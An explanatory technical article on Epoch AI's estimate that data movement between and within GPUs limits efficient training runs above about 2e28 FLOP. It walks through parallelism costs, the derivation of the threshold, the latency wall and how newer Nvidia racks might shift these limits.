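# Epoch AI's estimate that data movement lowers GPU utilization in training runs above about 1e28 FLOP

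## What does the estimate say, and why does a larger training run have to move more data?

Training a large language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, through many rounds of arithmetic. The size of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Developers spread the largest runs over tens of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips built for fast arithmetic. The GPUs must exchange intermediate results, and each GPU must move numbers between its memory and its arithmetic circuits. As long as the arithmetic takes longer than this data movement, the movement barely slows training. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimated how large a run can get before the data movement takes longer than the arithmetic.

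Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, and David Schneider-Joseph, an outside collaborator, published the estimate in November 2024. It assumes a three-month training run on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token (a word or a piece of one), they put the utilization threshold at about 2e28 FLOP. Above that size, the model's necessary computations use a shrinking share of the cluster's peak arithmetic speed. This share is called model FLOP utilization (MFU), and the threshold is the point where it drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. They also estimate a "latency wall" at about 2e31 FLOP. No number of GPUs could finish a run of that size in three months, because some steps must happen in sequence and each has a minimum delay.

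Both figures are also sometimes rounded. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph write "about 1e28" and "about 1e31" in their abstract. Epoch AI's plain-language version, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, has 1e28 in its subtitle and 2e28 in the text below. A factor of two matters little in such a rough estimate, except when someone uses the estimate to work out a date.

Of the two figures, only the second is a hard limit. Epoch AI describes runs above the first, 2e28 FLOP, as infeasible to do efficiently. Just above that threshold, extra GPUs still help, but less than they should. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization there to fall roughly with the cube root or the fourth root of the number of GPUs, so a developer who buys ten times as many gets about five times the work out of them. A rich enough developer could accept that waste. All of this is theory, because a direct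 test would take millions of GPUs.

### What a training step moves

A training step begins with a batch of text, often several million tokens. In the forward pass, the model turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and sends them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the activations by weight matrices, which hold the model's parameters. The final output is a prediction of the next token. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which shows how each parameter should change to improve the predictions. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two of the same size in the backward pass. An optimizer then updates the parameters. The next step uses the new values, so it cannot start until the update is finished.

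To multiply two matrices, a GPU reads both from its main memory, does the arithmetic and writes the result back. For two square matrices with *d* rows and *d* columns, that takes about 2*d*³ operations but only 3*d*² numbers read or written. The arithmetic circuits therefore stay busy when the matrices are large but sit idle part of the time when they are small. On an H100, which can do about 2e15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, moving the data takes as long as the arithmetic when the matrices are roughly 900 by 900. If the work is split into much smaller blocks, memory speed limits how fast the GPU can run.

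That memory is the fastest of the three places where data moves. An H100 reads and writes it at 3.35 terabytes per second. The links inside a node are the next fastest. A node is a group of GPUs (eight in Nvidia's DGX H100) that share a fast connection called NVLink, which Nvidia rates at 900 gigabytes per second for the H100, counting both directions. The network between nodes, usually InfiniBand, is the slowest. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put it at 2e11 16-bit numbers per second each way for the whole node. That is 50 gigabytes per second each way for each GPU, or 100 counting both directions. A GPU can therefore exchange data with its own memory more than thirty times as fast as with a GPU in another node.

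### Four ways to divide the work

How much traffic goes over each of these connections depends on how the developer divides the run.

Data parallelism divides the batch among groups of GPUs. Each group holds a complete copy of the model and runs the forward and backward passes on its own share of the tokens without communicating with the other groups. Before the update, the groups have to add up their gradients with an all-reduce, an exchange after which every participating GPU holds the sum of all the partial results. This happens only once per training step, but it moves a lot of data, because each GPU receives about two numbers for every parameter it holds.

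Tensor parallelism splits weight matrices across GPUs. Each GPU processes the same tokens with its own piece of a matrix and produces only part of the result, so the GPUs must combine their parts with an all-reduce of activations after every one or two multiplications. No other method requires such frequent communication, so developers at the time of the estimate kept tensor parallelism on fast links such as NVLink.

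Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers into stages that run on different GPUs. Each stage passes every token's activations to the next, and the gradients return the same way on the backward pass. This moves a modest amount of data, but it leaves GPUs idle for part of the time, which is called the "pipeline bubble". If a whole batch went through eight stages in one piece, seven of the eight would be idle at any moment. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches and send them through one after another. With 32 microbatches and a simple schedule, the idle share falls from 88% to 18%, and more sophisticated schedules can remove it. But each microbatch is a smaller matrix, so the GPUs again spend time waiting for memory.

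Expert parallelism exists only for sparse, or mixture-of-experts, models. Their layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks one or a few of them for each token. Different GPUs hold different experts, so in every such layer a token's activations have to move to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, and the results then have to move onward.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that this list is complete. GPUs can split a single matrix multiplication in only two ways, by tokens or by pieces of the weight matrix. Any further division of the work assigns different multiplications to different GPUs, either by layer or by expert.

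Combining the methods reduces the traffic needed for a cluster of a given size, because the traffic from each method grows with the number of parts it makes (more slowly for tensor parallelism), while the size of the cluster is the product of those numbers. For example, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-180B, a dense model with 180 billion parameters released in 2023, using 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism on 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. There were 64 copies of the model, each spread over 64 GPUs.

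The batch was about 4.2 million tokens, so each copy received 65,536 tokens per step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume four microbatches for every pipeline stage. On that assumption, a typical multiplication on one GPU combined 2,048 tokens with a 12,288 × 6,144 piece of a weight matrix. This took about a millisecond on the A100, the H100's predecessor. An H100 at peak speed would take 0.3 milliseconds in 16-bit arithmetic.

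At these sizes, the choice of link matters a lot. After two such multiplications, which together take 0.6 milliseconds on an H100, the eight GPUs of a tensor-parallel group have to all-reduce the activations of 2,048 tokens. At the speeds above, this takes about 0.2 milliseconds over NVLink, which is tolerable, but about 1.8 milliseconds over InfiniBand, three times as long as the arithmetic.

### Why a deadline makes the traffic worse

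Epoch AI notes that data movement would not limit the size of a run if developers could train for as long as they liked, provided the model fits in the cluster's memory. But runs rarely last more than six months, because hardware and methods go out of date and developers don't want to release a model that is already behind. Epoch AI has separately estimated that the training time of frontier models has grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense. Most of the growth in training compute therefore has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from more GPUs. The original Transformer, the 2017 model behind today's language models, trained on 8 GPUs for 12 hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trained on around 16,000 GPUs for two months.

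Suppose a training run is 100 times as large as an earlier one and uses 100 times as many GPUs to finish in the same three months. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 result on how best to use a given amount of computation, the developer should train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger run has ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. If the batch size stays the same, the run also has ten times as many steps, and each step has a tenth of the time. A step involves ten times as much arithmetic because the model is ten times as large, but 100 times as many GPUs share it, so each GPU does a tenth of its former work per step. Each GPU therefore multiplies smaller matrices and has to stop to exchange results more often.

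On 4,096 H100s running at peak speed, the arithmetic for one Falcon training step would take about 1.1 seconds. Each GPU holds 2.8 billion parameters, and receiving the gradients for them over InfiniBand takes about 0.22 seconds. Most of this exchange can happen during the arithmetic, because GPUs can communicate and calculate at the same time. If the developer used eight times as many GPUs to finish eight times sooner, with all the added GPUs used for data parallelism, the arithmetic would shrink to 0.14 seconds per step. The exchange would still take 0.22 seconds, because each GPU would hold as many parameters as before, so the network would limit the speed of each step.

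The developer could use the extra GPUs in other ways, but each has a drawback. Splitting the matrices across more than eight GPUs moves the frequent all-reduces from within the node to InfiniBand. Adding pipeline stages requires more microbatches, which makes the multiplications smaller. A larger batch would ease nearly all of these problems, but only up to the critical batch size, beyond which more tokens per step bring sharply diminishing returns.

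### How far away the threshold is

When the estimate came out, the largest run Epoch AI knew of was about 5e25 FLOP, or 1/400 of the threshold. Epoch AI's current summary of key findings still lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP, but that entry looks out of date. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, cites a New York Times figure, based on Epoch AI's estimates, of nearly 1e27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. The article also reports plans to bring 400,000 online for what comes next. Using four times as many GPUs for the same length of time and at the same efficiency would make a run of about 4e27 FLOP, a fifth of the H100 threshold.

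In 2024 Epoch AI expected runs to reach the threshold in "around 3 years", counting from 5e25 FLOP at a growth rate of 4 to 5x a year. At those rates, the required 400-fold increase, to 2e28 FLOP, would take 3.7 to 4.3 years. The estimate is still about right if growth is counted from December 2023, when Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Epoch AI puts at 5e25 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also estimate three years, but they start from a largest run of about 1e26 FLOP and round the threshold to 1e28. That 100-fold increase takes 3.2 years at their growth rate of 4.2x a year.

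It is better to project again from recent runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020. The threshold is 40 times Grok 4's compute, so at that rate training runs would reach it in late 2027. It is 20 times GPT-6 Astra's, which gives a date of mid-2028. The dates differ because the record only doubled in the fourteen months between the two models, while the trend would have multiplied it by more than six. The slowdown may be temporary, since the record has never risen smoothly and Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Still, it is a reason to prefer the later date.

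The supply of hardware supports the same conclusion. A run of 2e28 FLOP in three months would need about 2.6 million H100s at peak speed, and more in practice. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Lee (2025) projected in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin could do over 225 runs of GPT-4's size each month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took between 1e25 and 4e25 FLOP, a single run using all of Fairwater for three months would reach about 7e27 to 2.7e28 FLOP. But developers do not usually give an entire site to one run. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users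 explorer* (2026).

Training runs could well grow more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year, half the rate of training runs. Leading developers have outpaced chip sales by taking a growing share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI warns that within a few years their growth may depend much more directly on total production. If training runs slowed to 2.5x a year from GPT-6 Astra onward, they would reach 2e28 FLOP around the end of 2029. On present evidence, the best single guess for reaching that size is 2028, a little later than was forecast in 2024.

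## How does the model arrive at about 2e28 FLOP?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reach 2e28 FLOP both with a hand calculation from a few datasheet numbers and with a computer simulation that adds details the calculation leaves out. The two results agree closely, but both methods use the same simplified picture of a language model and similar assumptions about its batch size and depth, so the agreement is weaker support for the estimate than it seems.

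### A simplified language model

The toy model is a stack of L identical blocks. Each block has two weight matrices: the first turns a token's d_model activations into a longer list of d_ff numbers, and the second turns that list back into d_model numbers. In large language models d_model is around 10,000, and d_ff is typically a few times larger. A sparse model has E copies of each pair of matrices (the experts) and sends every token to one of them. E is then also the sparsity factor, the ratio of the model's total parameters to those it uses for each token. A dense model has E = 1. The total number of parameters is

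N_p = 2 × L × E × d_model × d_ff.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count arithmetic in multiply-accumulates (MAC), each of which is two FLOP. Training on one token takes 3 MAC for each parameter used, including the backward pass.

A real Transformer also has attention layers, in which each token draws on earlier ones. Their weight matrices fit into the toy model's blocks, but the step that compares tokens with each other does not, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave it out. They also ignore normalization, nonlinear functions and the conversion of tokens into activations and back. These omissions remove little arithmetic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, puts the core attention computation at about 2% of the total in its pretraining setup. But attention can matter more for data movement, which is one reason Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their results optimistic.

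Most of the toy model's other simplifications are optimistic too. In the model, the router spreads tokens evenly, so no GPU waits for one with an overloaded expert. Each token goes to one expert per block, whereas many current models use several and have to combine their outputs. GPUs never fail, and they have enough memory to keep all their activations instead of recomputing some. For a given batch size and model shape, a real run would therefore probably lose efficiency at a smaller size than the toy model predicts.

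### What each kind of parallelism costs

The table below gives the number of words (single numbers, usually 16 bits each) that all the GPUs together receive in one training step. Data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism divide the work into N_DP, N_TP, N_PP and N_EP parts, respectively, and b is the batch size in tokens. The interleaving factor i is the number of separate groups of layers on each pipeline stage, which is 1 in a simple schedule.

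| Method | Words received per training step |
|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2 × N_p × (N_DP − 1) |
| Tensor parallelism (for large N_TP) | about 8 × b × L × √(d_model × d_ff × N_TP) |
| Pipeline parallelism | 2 × b × d_model × (i × N_PP − 1) |
| Expert parallelism | 2 × b × d_model × (L − 1) × (N_EP − 1) / N_EP |

The 2 in the first row comes from the two steps of an all-reduce. Adding up N partial results and sending the sum to the other N − 1 GPUs each take at least N − 1 messages. In the pipeline and expert rows, the 2 stands for the forward and backward passes. A single transfer can often serve both pipeline and expert parallelism, since a token that moves to the next pipeline stage can go straight to its next expert.

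Developers reduce data traffic by combining parallelism methods. For a dense model of roughly GPT-3's shape (L = 96, d_model = 12,288, d_ff = 49,152), trained on 4,096 GPUs with a batch of 4 million tokens, data parallelism alone would move about 9.5e14 words per step. Splitting the same cluster into 128-way data and 32-way pipeline parallelism would move 3.3e13, about 1/29 as much.

Tensor parallelism looks bad at this scale because splitting the matrices just eight ways would add about 1.3e14 words of traffic, four times as much as the other two methods combined. *Collective Communication for Distributed LLM Systems* (2026) cites measurements from tensor-parallel training of a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. Communication took 17% of the step time on 8 H100s, which fit in one node, and 43% on 32, where traffic had to leave the node.

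Tensor-parallel traffic grows only with the square root of the number of parts, because a developer can cut a matrix along both its rows and its columns. Tensor parallelism is therefore the best method to expand in very large clusters. If network traffic were the only concern, a cluster 16 times as large should have four times as many tensor-parallel parts and twice as many of each of the data-parallel and pipeline-parallel parts, and its total traffic per step would only double.

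### From bandwidth to a run size

For the hand calculation, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat a whole DGX H100 node as one large GPU, because the network between nodes is the tightest bottleneck. Three numbers describe the node:

- C = 3.96e15 MAC per second, its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic
- B_net = 2e11 words per second, the rate at which it can receive data from other nodes
- B_DRAM = 6.7e12 words per second, the rate at which it can read from main memory while writing at the same rate

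Epoch AI assumes the developer uses pipeline and expert parallelism as much as possible, so each node works on one block and one expert. It ignores the traffic from both, which is small compared with the traffic from tensor parallelism. It then calculates how finely the developer can split the weight matrices and the batch before data movement takes longer than arithmetic.

**The network limits how small the pieces of the weight matrices can be.** Suppose each node holds a d′ × d′ piece of each of its block's two matrices and processes b′ tokens at a time, a nanobatch. Each nanobatch takes six multiplications, two forward and four backward, or 6 × d′² × b′ MAC. The node also takes part in four all-reduces of d′ × b′ activations and receives two words for each, which makes 8 × d′ × b′ words. The arithmetic and the communication take equally long when

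d′ = 4C / (3 × B_net) = 26,400.

The nanobatch size cancels out. With smaller pieces, the arithmetic shrinks faster than the traffic, and the node waits for the network.

**Memory limits how small the nanobatch can be.** In the backward pass, each nanobatch contributes to a running total of the gradients. The node has to read d′² old values from memory and write d′² new ones, whether the nanobatch is large or small, while it performs d′² × b′ MAC. These take equally long when

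b′ = C / B_DRAM = 591 tokens.

A DGX H100 node can't avoid this limit by keeping its weights and gradients in SRAM, the small, fast memory on the chips themselves. They would take up 4 × d′² words, or 2.8 billion, and the node's SRAM holds only 487 million.

**The two minimum sizes fix the largest efficient cluster.** With L pipeline stages, the schedule that leaves no GPU idle needs about 2L microbatches. Data parallelism can then split the batch b / (2 × L × E × b′) ways before the nanobatches become too small. Tensor parallelism can split each matrix d_model × d_ff / d′² ways. Multiplying these two numbers by the L pipeline stages and the E experts gives

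largest efficient number of nodes = b × N_p / (4 × L × E × d′² × b′).

**Scaling laws turn the cluster into a training run.** The cluster can grow in proportion to the number of parameters. The work grows faster, with the square of that number, because the Chinchilla law calls for 20 tokens per parameter and each token uses N_p / E parameters, for a total of 60 × N_p² / E MAC. So at some model size, the work outgrows what the largest efficient cluster can do in the available time t. Setting the two equal gives the threshold:

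T = 1/(960 × E) × [(b / L) × C × t / (d′² × b′)]² MAC.

For a dense model with b = 4 million tokens, L = 100 and t = three months (7.9e6 seconds), T is about 9.6e27 MAC, or 1.9e28 FLOP. The corresponding model has 12.6 trillion parameters (Epoch AI rounds this to "around 15 trillion") and trains on about 250 trillion tokens. The cluster has 307,000 nodes, or 2.5 million H100s, arranged as 100 pipeline stages, 34 data-parallel copies and about 90 tensor-parallel pieces.

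At this size the cluster would complete eight training steps a second, and each node would process 200 nanobatches per step. A single multiplication would take about 0.1 milliseconds, well above the few microseconds at which fixed delays start to matter. The gradient exchange between the data-parallel copies, which the calculation of d′ leaves out, would take about 14 milliseconds of each 125-millisecond step. Including it would lower the threshold somewhat but not change its order of magnitude.

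### Why the faster H100 has a lower threshold

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that the result depends on the square of most inputs and on the fourth power of d′. They trust it only to within an order of magnitude or two. They do not spell out how it depends on the hardware, but substituting the expressions for d′ and b′ into the formula shows that

T is proportional to B_net⁴ × B_DRAM² / C⁴.

With everything else fixed, doubling the network bandwidth multiplies the threshold by 16, and doubling the arithmetic speed divides it by 16. A faster chip finishes each piece of work sooner, so it needs larger pieces to stay busy while data arrives, and a given model and batch can be split into fewer pieces of that size.

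| Node | C (MAC/s) | B_net (words/s) | B_DRAM (words/s) | Threshold, dense model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 (V100) | 5.0e14 | 2.5e10 | 1.8e12 | 1e27 |
| DGX A100 | 1.25e15 | 1.0e11 | 3.1e12 | 3e28 |
| DGX H100 | 3.96e15 | 2.0e11 | 6.7e12 | 2e28 |

From the V100 to the A100, network bandwidth quadrupled while arithmetic speed rose 2.5-fold, so the threshold rose about twentyfold. From the A100 to the H100, arithmetic speed rose 3.2-fold but network and memory bandwidth only about doubled, so the threshold fell by a quarter, from 2.6e28 to 1.9e28 FLOP before rounding. The H100 is still the better chip for a large run, because an A100 cluster at its threshold would need about 10.5 million GPUs, more than four times as many as an H100 cluster at its threshold.

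Fourth powers also magnify small errors in the inputs. For example, the formula uses a higher peak speed than an H100 reaches in practice. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how to filter training data, cites Bekman's *Machine Learning Engineering Open Book* for a maximum achievable speed of 794.5 trillion operations per second in 16-bit matrix multiplication, against an official peak of 989 trillion. Using this 20% lower speed raises the threshold to 4.6e28 FLOP. A similar shortfall in network bandwidth would more than halve the threshold. But some network switches can add up partial results, which cuts the traffic of an all-reduce by about half. If every all-reduce worked that way, the threshold would be 16 times as high. The hand calculation therefore supports a rough estimate of around 1e28 FLOP much better than it supports the specific figure of 2e28.

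### The full simulation

In the simulation, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph drop several simplifications. They follow data through each level of a GPU's memory, add a fixed delay to every multiplication, and use the clock speeds that hot GPUs sustain instead of those in the datasheet. They model NVLink and InfiniBand separately and include the pipeline and expert traffic. They also account for communication that cannot overlap with arithmetic, such as the transfers while a pipeline fills and empties.

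The program starts from a run size and uses scaling rules to set the model's shape and batch size. It then tries every way of dividing the work among a given number of GPUs and keeps the fastest. It repeats this for different cluster sizes until it finds the smallest one that can finish the run in three months. The size of that cluster determines the MFU.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, tried the method on the GTX 580, the graphics card used to train AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, in 2012. The simulator estimated the card's threshold at 1e26 FLOP. A training run of that size would have used 16 million cards, with 1,024-way data, 32-way pipeline and 512-way tensor parallelism. Several of the card's specifications, including its network delays, were guesses.

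For Nvidia's data-center GPUs, the simulated thresholds for three-month runs are:

| GPU | Dense models (FLOP) | Sparse models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3e27 | 2e27 |
| A100 | 3e28 | 2e29 |
| H100 | 2e28 | 7e28 |

The dense results match the hand calculation for the A100 and H100 and are within a factor of three for the V100. They are close even though batch size and depth vary in the simulation, because the formula depends on them only through their ratio, b / L, which only rises from 40,000 to about 45,000. By the simulation's scaling rules, a dense run of 2e28 FLOP has a batch of about 27 million tokens and nearly 600 blocks.

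For sparse models, the scaling rules let the batch size grow with the square root of E, which exactly cancels the E in the formula. But a sparse model uses fewer parameters per token than a dense model with the same training compute, so the rules give it fewer layers, which probably explains the higher thresholds on the A100 and H100.

### Beyond the threshold

Utilization falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs because of how the work is divided among them. Each GPU handles a block of work with three dimensions, one for tokens and two for the weight matrix. If a developer uses eight times as many GPUs for the same model and batch, with only data and tensor parallelism, each dimension halves. The arithmetic per GPU falls to an eighth, but the traffic, which depends on the block's surface area, falls only to a quarter. Communication therefore takes twice as long relative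 to arithmetic, and if it was already the bottleneck, utilization halves. If pipeline parallelism can absorb part of the division, it takes 16 times as many GPUs to halve utilization. This decline continues until fixed delays become the bottleneck, after which adding GPUs no longer speeds up training.

### Utilization in actual training runs

If an H100 can sustain 794.5 of its 989 trillion operations per second, the 80% criterion corresponds to an MFU of about 64% in 16-bit arithmetic. Documented training runs fall below that even at a tiny fraction of the threshold size. *Deep Ignorance* reports 56% on 128 H100s. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports about 54% for Meta's Llama 3 405B in benchmarks on 576 to 2,304 H100s, compared with 41% in Meta's own training run on 16,000.

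Software could explain the drop from 54% to 41% at least as well as the start of the predicted decline. Patel and Nishball found that better software alone raised the MFU of a GPT-3 benchmark on 128 H100s from 34% to 54% during 2024, so any comparison with an older run is suspect. In a cleaner test, they scaled a Llama 3 70B benchmark from 64 to 2,048 H100s by adding data-parallel copies and changing nothing else. MFU fell from 54.5% to 53.7% in 16-bit arithmetic, and from 38.1% to 35.5% in 8-bit. The loss was larger with the faster 8-bit arithmetic, as the theory predicts, but the effect is small.

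More recent figures are mostly lower. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes training Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, on up to 4,096 H100-generation GPUs. Each GPU processed 723 tokens per second, which works out to an MFU of about 31%. The engineers kept about 80% of the ideal speedup at that size and name communication as a greater limit than arithmetic speed. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 trillion operations per second per GPU for DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model, on 1,024 H100s. That is about 19% of their 8-bit peak, even though the benchmark forced the router to spread tokens evenly, as in the toy model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives 21% on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or 18% when the average includes the slow steps after restarts.

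Low utilization is therefore normal well before the threshold, and Epoch AI allows for it in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which assumes an MFU of 30% for a hypothetical run of 5e28 FLOP. But none of these measurements tests the prediction, because even the largest run measured, Meta's Llama run, took about 4e25 FLOP, 1/500 of the threshold. Clusters have grown since, and *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes software that Meta built for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. For a cluster of 100,000, which is 1/25 as large as the one in the hand calculation, the theory predicts almost no loss from data movement.

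## How far can better hardware move the threshold?

More network or memory bandwidth raises the threshold but does not reduce latency, the minimum time that each multiplication and each exchange between GPUs takes. As training runs grow, H100s reach the bandwidth limit well before the latency limit, but Nvidia's newest systems probably reach the latency limit first.

### The latency wall

In the toy model, a batch goes through two multiplications per block on the forward pass and two on the backward pass, and each has to wait for the one before it. (The backward pass has two more per block, for the weight gradients, but GPUs can do those at the same time.) If each multiplication takes at least t_L seconds, including the exchange that follows it, a training step takes at least

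4 × L × t_L.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set t_L at 9 microseconds. With 100 blocks, a training step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so at most 2.2 billion steps fit into three months. At 4 million tokens per step, the run can cover 8.8e15 tokens, enough for a model with 440 trillion parameters. The latency wall is the compute needed to train that model, about 2e31 FLOP.

A developer could reach the wall only by sending each batch through the pipeline as fast as possible, which leaves most GPUs idle. An efficient schedule sends 2L nanobatches through each stage and performs six multiplications on each. This takes 12 × L × t_L, three times as long, so the largest model is a third as big. Because training compute grows with the square of model size, the limit for efficient training is a ninth of the wall, or about 3e30 FLOP.

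Erdil and Schneider-Joseph got the 9 microseconds by doubling a measured delay to allow for the network. They timed smaller and smaller multiplications on an A100 with Nvidia's standard software, and none took less than about 4.5 microseconds. The network allowance looks optimistic, since they also cite about 10 microseconds for an all-reduce among just the eight GPUs of one node. It assumes a better all-reduce, with a delay that does not grow with the number of GPUs. Because the limit depends on the square of the delay, a total of 18 microseconds would lower it to about 6e30 FLOP.

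In August 2024, Epoch AI had put the wall at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP, a range centered on nearly the same figure, but it used very different assumptions. It assumed 13.7 microseconds per multiplication when the exchange stays inside a node and 50 when it involves 16 nodes. It counted eight sequential multiplications per layer instead of four, and its scaling rule gives a 700-trillion-parameter model about 900 layers. It also allowed nine months for training and batches of 60 million tokens, a rumored figure for GPT-4. The longer deadline and larger batches raise the wall about 2,000-fold, but the longer delays and deeper models cancel most or all of that increase. The match is therefore partly luck, and Epoch AI was also building on Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's work.

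### Simulated improvements to the H100

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated training on H100s with a tenth of the usual delays, a reduction they consider about the best possible without a fundamentally different technology. They also simulated a hypothetical network that connects any number of GPUs at NVLink speed.

| Hardware | Threshold, dense models (FLOP) | Threshold, sparse models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
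| H100 | 2e28 | 7e28 |
| Tenfold lower latency | 1e29 | 7e28 |
| NVLink speed everywhere | 4e29 | 7e29 |
| NVLink speed and tenfold lower latency | 5e31 | 1e32 |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and tenfold lower latency | 9e31 | 6e32 |

For dense models, lower latency alone raises the threshold fivefold and NVLink speed alone raises it twentyfold, but the two together raise it about 2,500-fold. Once the network is fast enough, latency becomes the main obstacle, so reducing it raises the threshold much more. The resulting threshold is above the original 2e31 FLOP wall because a tenfold cut in latency also raises the wall a hundredfold.

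Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that better interconnects could extend efficient training by at most two orders of magnitude, but their table shows an extension of more than three. The smaller figure follows from the latency formula, so it makes sense only for a cluster that already has enough bandwidth to reach about 1e30 FLOP.

The DGX H100 SuperPOD, one version of the H100 system, comes close to that. NVLink also connects its nodes to each other, so each node receives 9e11 words per second, 4.5 times as many as over InfiniBand. In the hand calculation, the smallest efficient piece of a weight matrix shrinks from 26,400 to 5,900 numbers on a side. The node's weights and gradients then take up about 140 million words and fit in its 487 million words of on-chip memory. The node no longer has to access main memory for every nanobatch, so a nanobatch can shrink from 591 tokens to 16.

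Latency limits the threshold to about 3e30 FLOP. If bandwidth were the only constraint, the threshold would be 1e34 FLOP, but at that scale a node would finish a multiplication in 0.14 microseconds, far less than the 9-microsecond minimum.

The simulation gives only 4e29 FLOP for NVLink speed everywhere, even though that network is twice as fast as the SuperPOD's, probably because the two methods treat delay differently. The hand calculation counts a multiplication as fully efficient if its arithmetic takes at least 9 microseconds, while the simulation adds a fixed delay to the arithmetic. If that delay is 4.5 microseconds, a GPU stays above 80% utilization only when the arithmetic takes at least 18 microseconds, which lowers the limit to about 6e29 FLOP. The simulation's treatment of delay is more realistic, so for a cluster with ample bandwidth and 2024 delays, a threshold of around 5e29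 FLOP is a better estimate than 3e30.

### Racks of 72 GPUs

A SuperPOD joins only 32 nodes by NVLink, so a cluster of millions of GPUs would still need InfiniBand between pods. Larger NVLink groups do raise the threshold, though. The hand calculation can treat a whole group as one node, and if the GPUs and network cards stay the same, the smallest efficient piece of work doesn't grow with the group. A group of 72 GPUs finishes that piece nine times as fast as a group of eight. The threshold scales with the square of that speed, so it rises 81-fold.

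Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is such a group, with 72 GPUs in one rack. Nvidia lists 360e15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but that figure assumes a shortcut for matrices in which half the numbers are zero. The dense rate, without the shortcut, is half that, 180e15 operations or 9e16 MAC per second. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists the same dense rate per GPU. The rack's memory bandwidth is 576 terabytes per second, or 1.44e14 words per second in each direction. For the network, Nvidia lists 72 InfiniBand cards at 400 gigabits per second each, or 1.8e12 words per second in total.

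With these inputs and the same model depth, batch size and deadline as before, the bandwidth formula gives a threshold of about 2e29 FLOP, ten times the H100's. The larger group and faster memory alone would raise the threshold about 460-fold. But each GPU is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 while its network card is no faster, which reduces that gain by a factor of about 40.

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 has the same listed 16-bit speed and memory bandwidth but twice the network speed, at 800 gigabits per second for each GPU. The Vera Rubin NVL72 improves on all three. Nvidia lists it at 288e15 dense operations and 1,400 terabytes of memory traffic per second, and WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* lists its network cards at 1.6 terabits per second for each GPU. Nvidia's network total for the rack is about an eighth higher, which would raise the last threshold in the table to 8e31 FLOP. Only the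 H100 row comes from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. The other rows are new calculations using their formula.

| Node | C (MAC/s) | B_net (words/s) | B_DRAM (words/s) | Smallest efficient multiplication | Threshold from bandwidth alone (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | 3.96e15 | 2.0e11 | 6.7e12 | 104 µs | 2e28 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 9.0e16 | 1.8e12 | 1.44e14 | 31 µs | 2e29 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 9.0e16 | 3.6e12 | 1.44e14 | 7.7 µs | 3e30 |
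| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 1.44e17 | 7.2e12 | 3.5e14 | 2.0 µs | 5e31 |

If delays have not changed since 2024, latency becomes the limit when the smallest efficient multiplication takes less than 9 microseconds. That multiplication takes well over 9 microseconds on a GB200 rack, slightly under 9 on a GB300 rack, and much less on a Rubin rack. GB300 and Rubin clusters would therefore stop being efficient at the same training run size, somewhere between 5e29 and 3e30 FLOP, and most of Rubin's extra bandwidth would not raise the threshold. Nvidia's specification sheets for these racks give no latency figures, so it is hard to tell how much the delays have improved.

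Treating a rack as one GPU ignores the traffic inside it. By the same formula, NVLink is fast enough for that traffic in a GB200 rack and only just fast enough in a GB300 rack. In a Rubin rack, NVLink would be a slightly tighter bottleneck than the network between racks, but latency would become a constraint before either of them.

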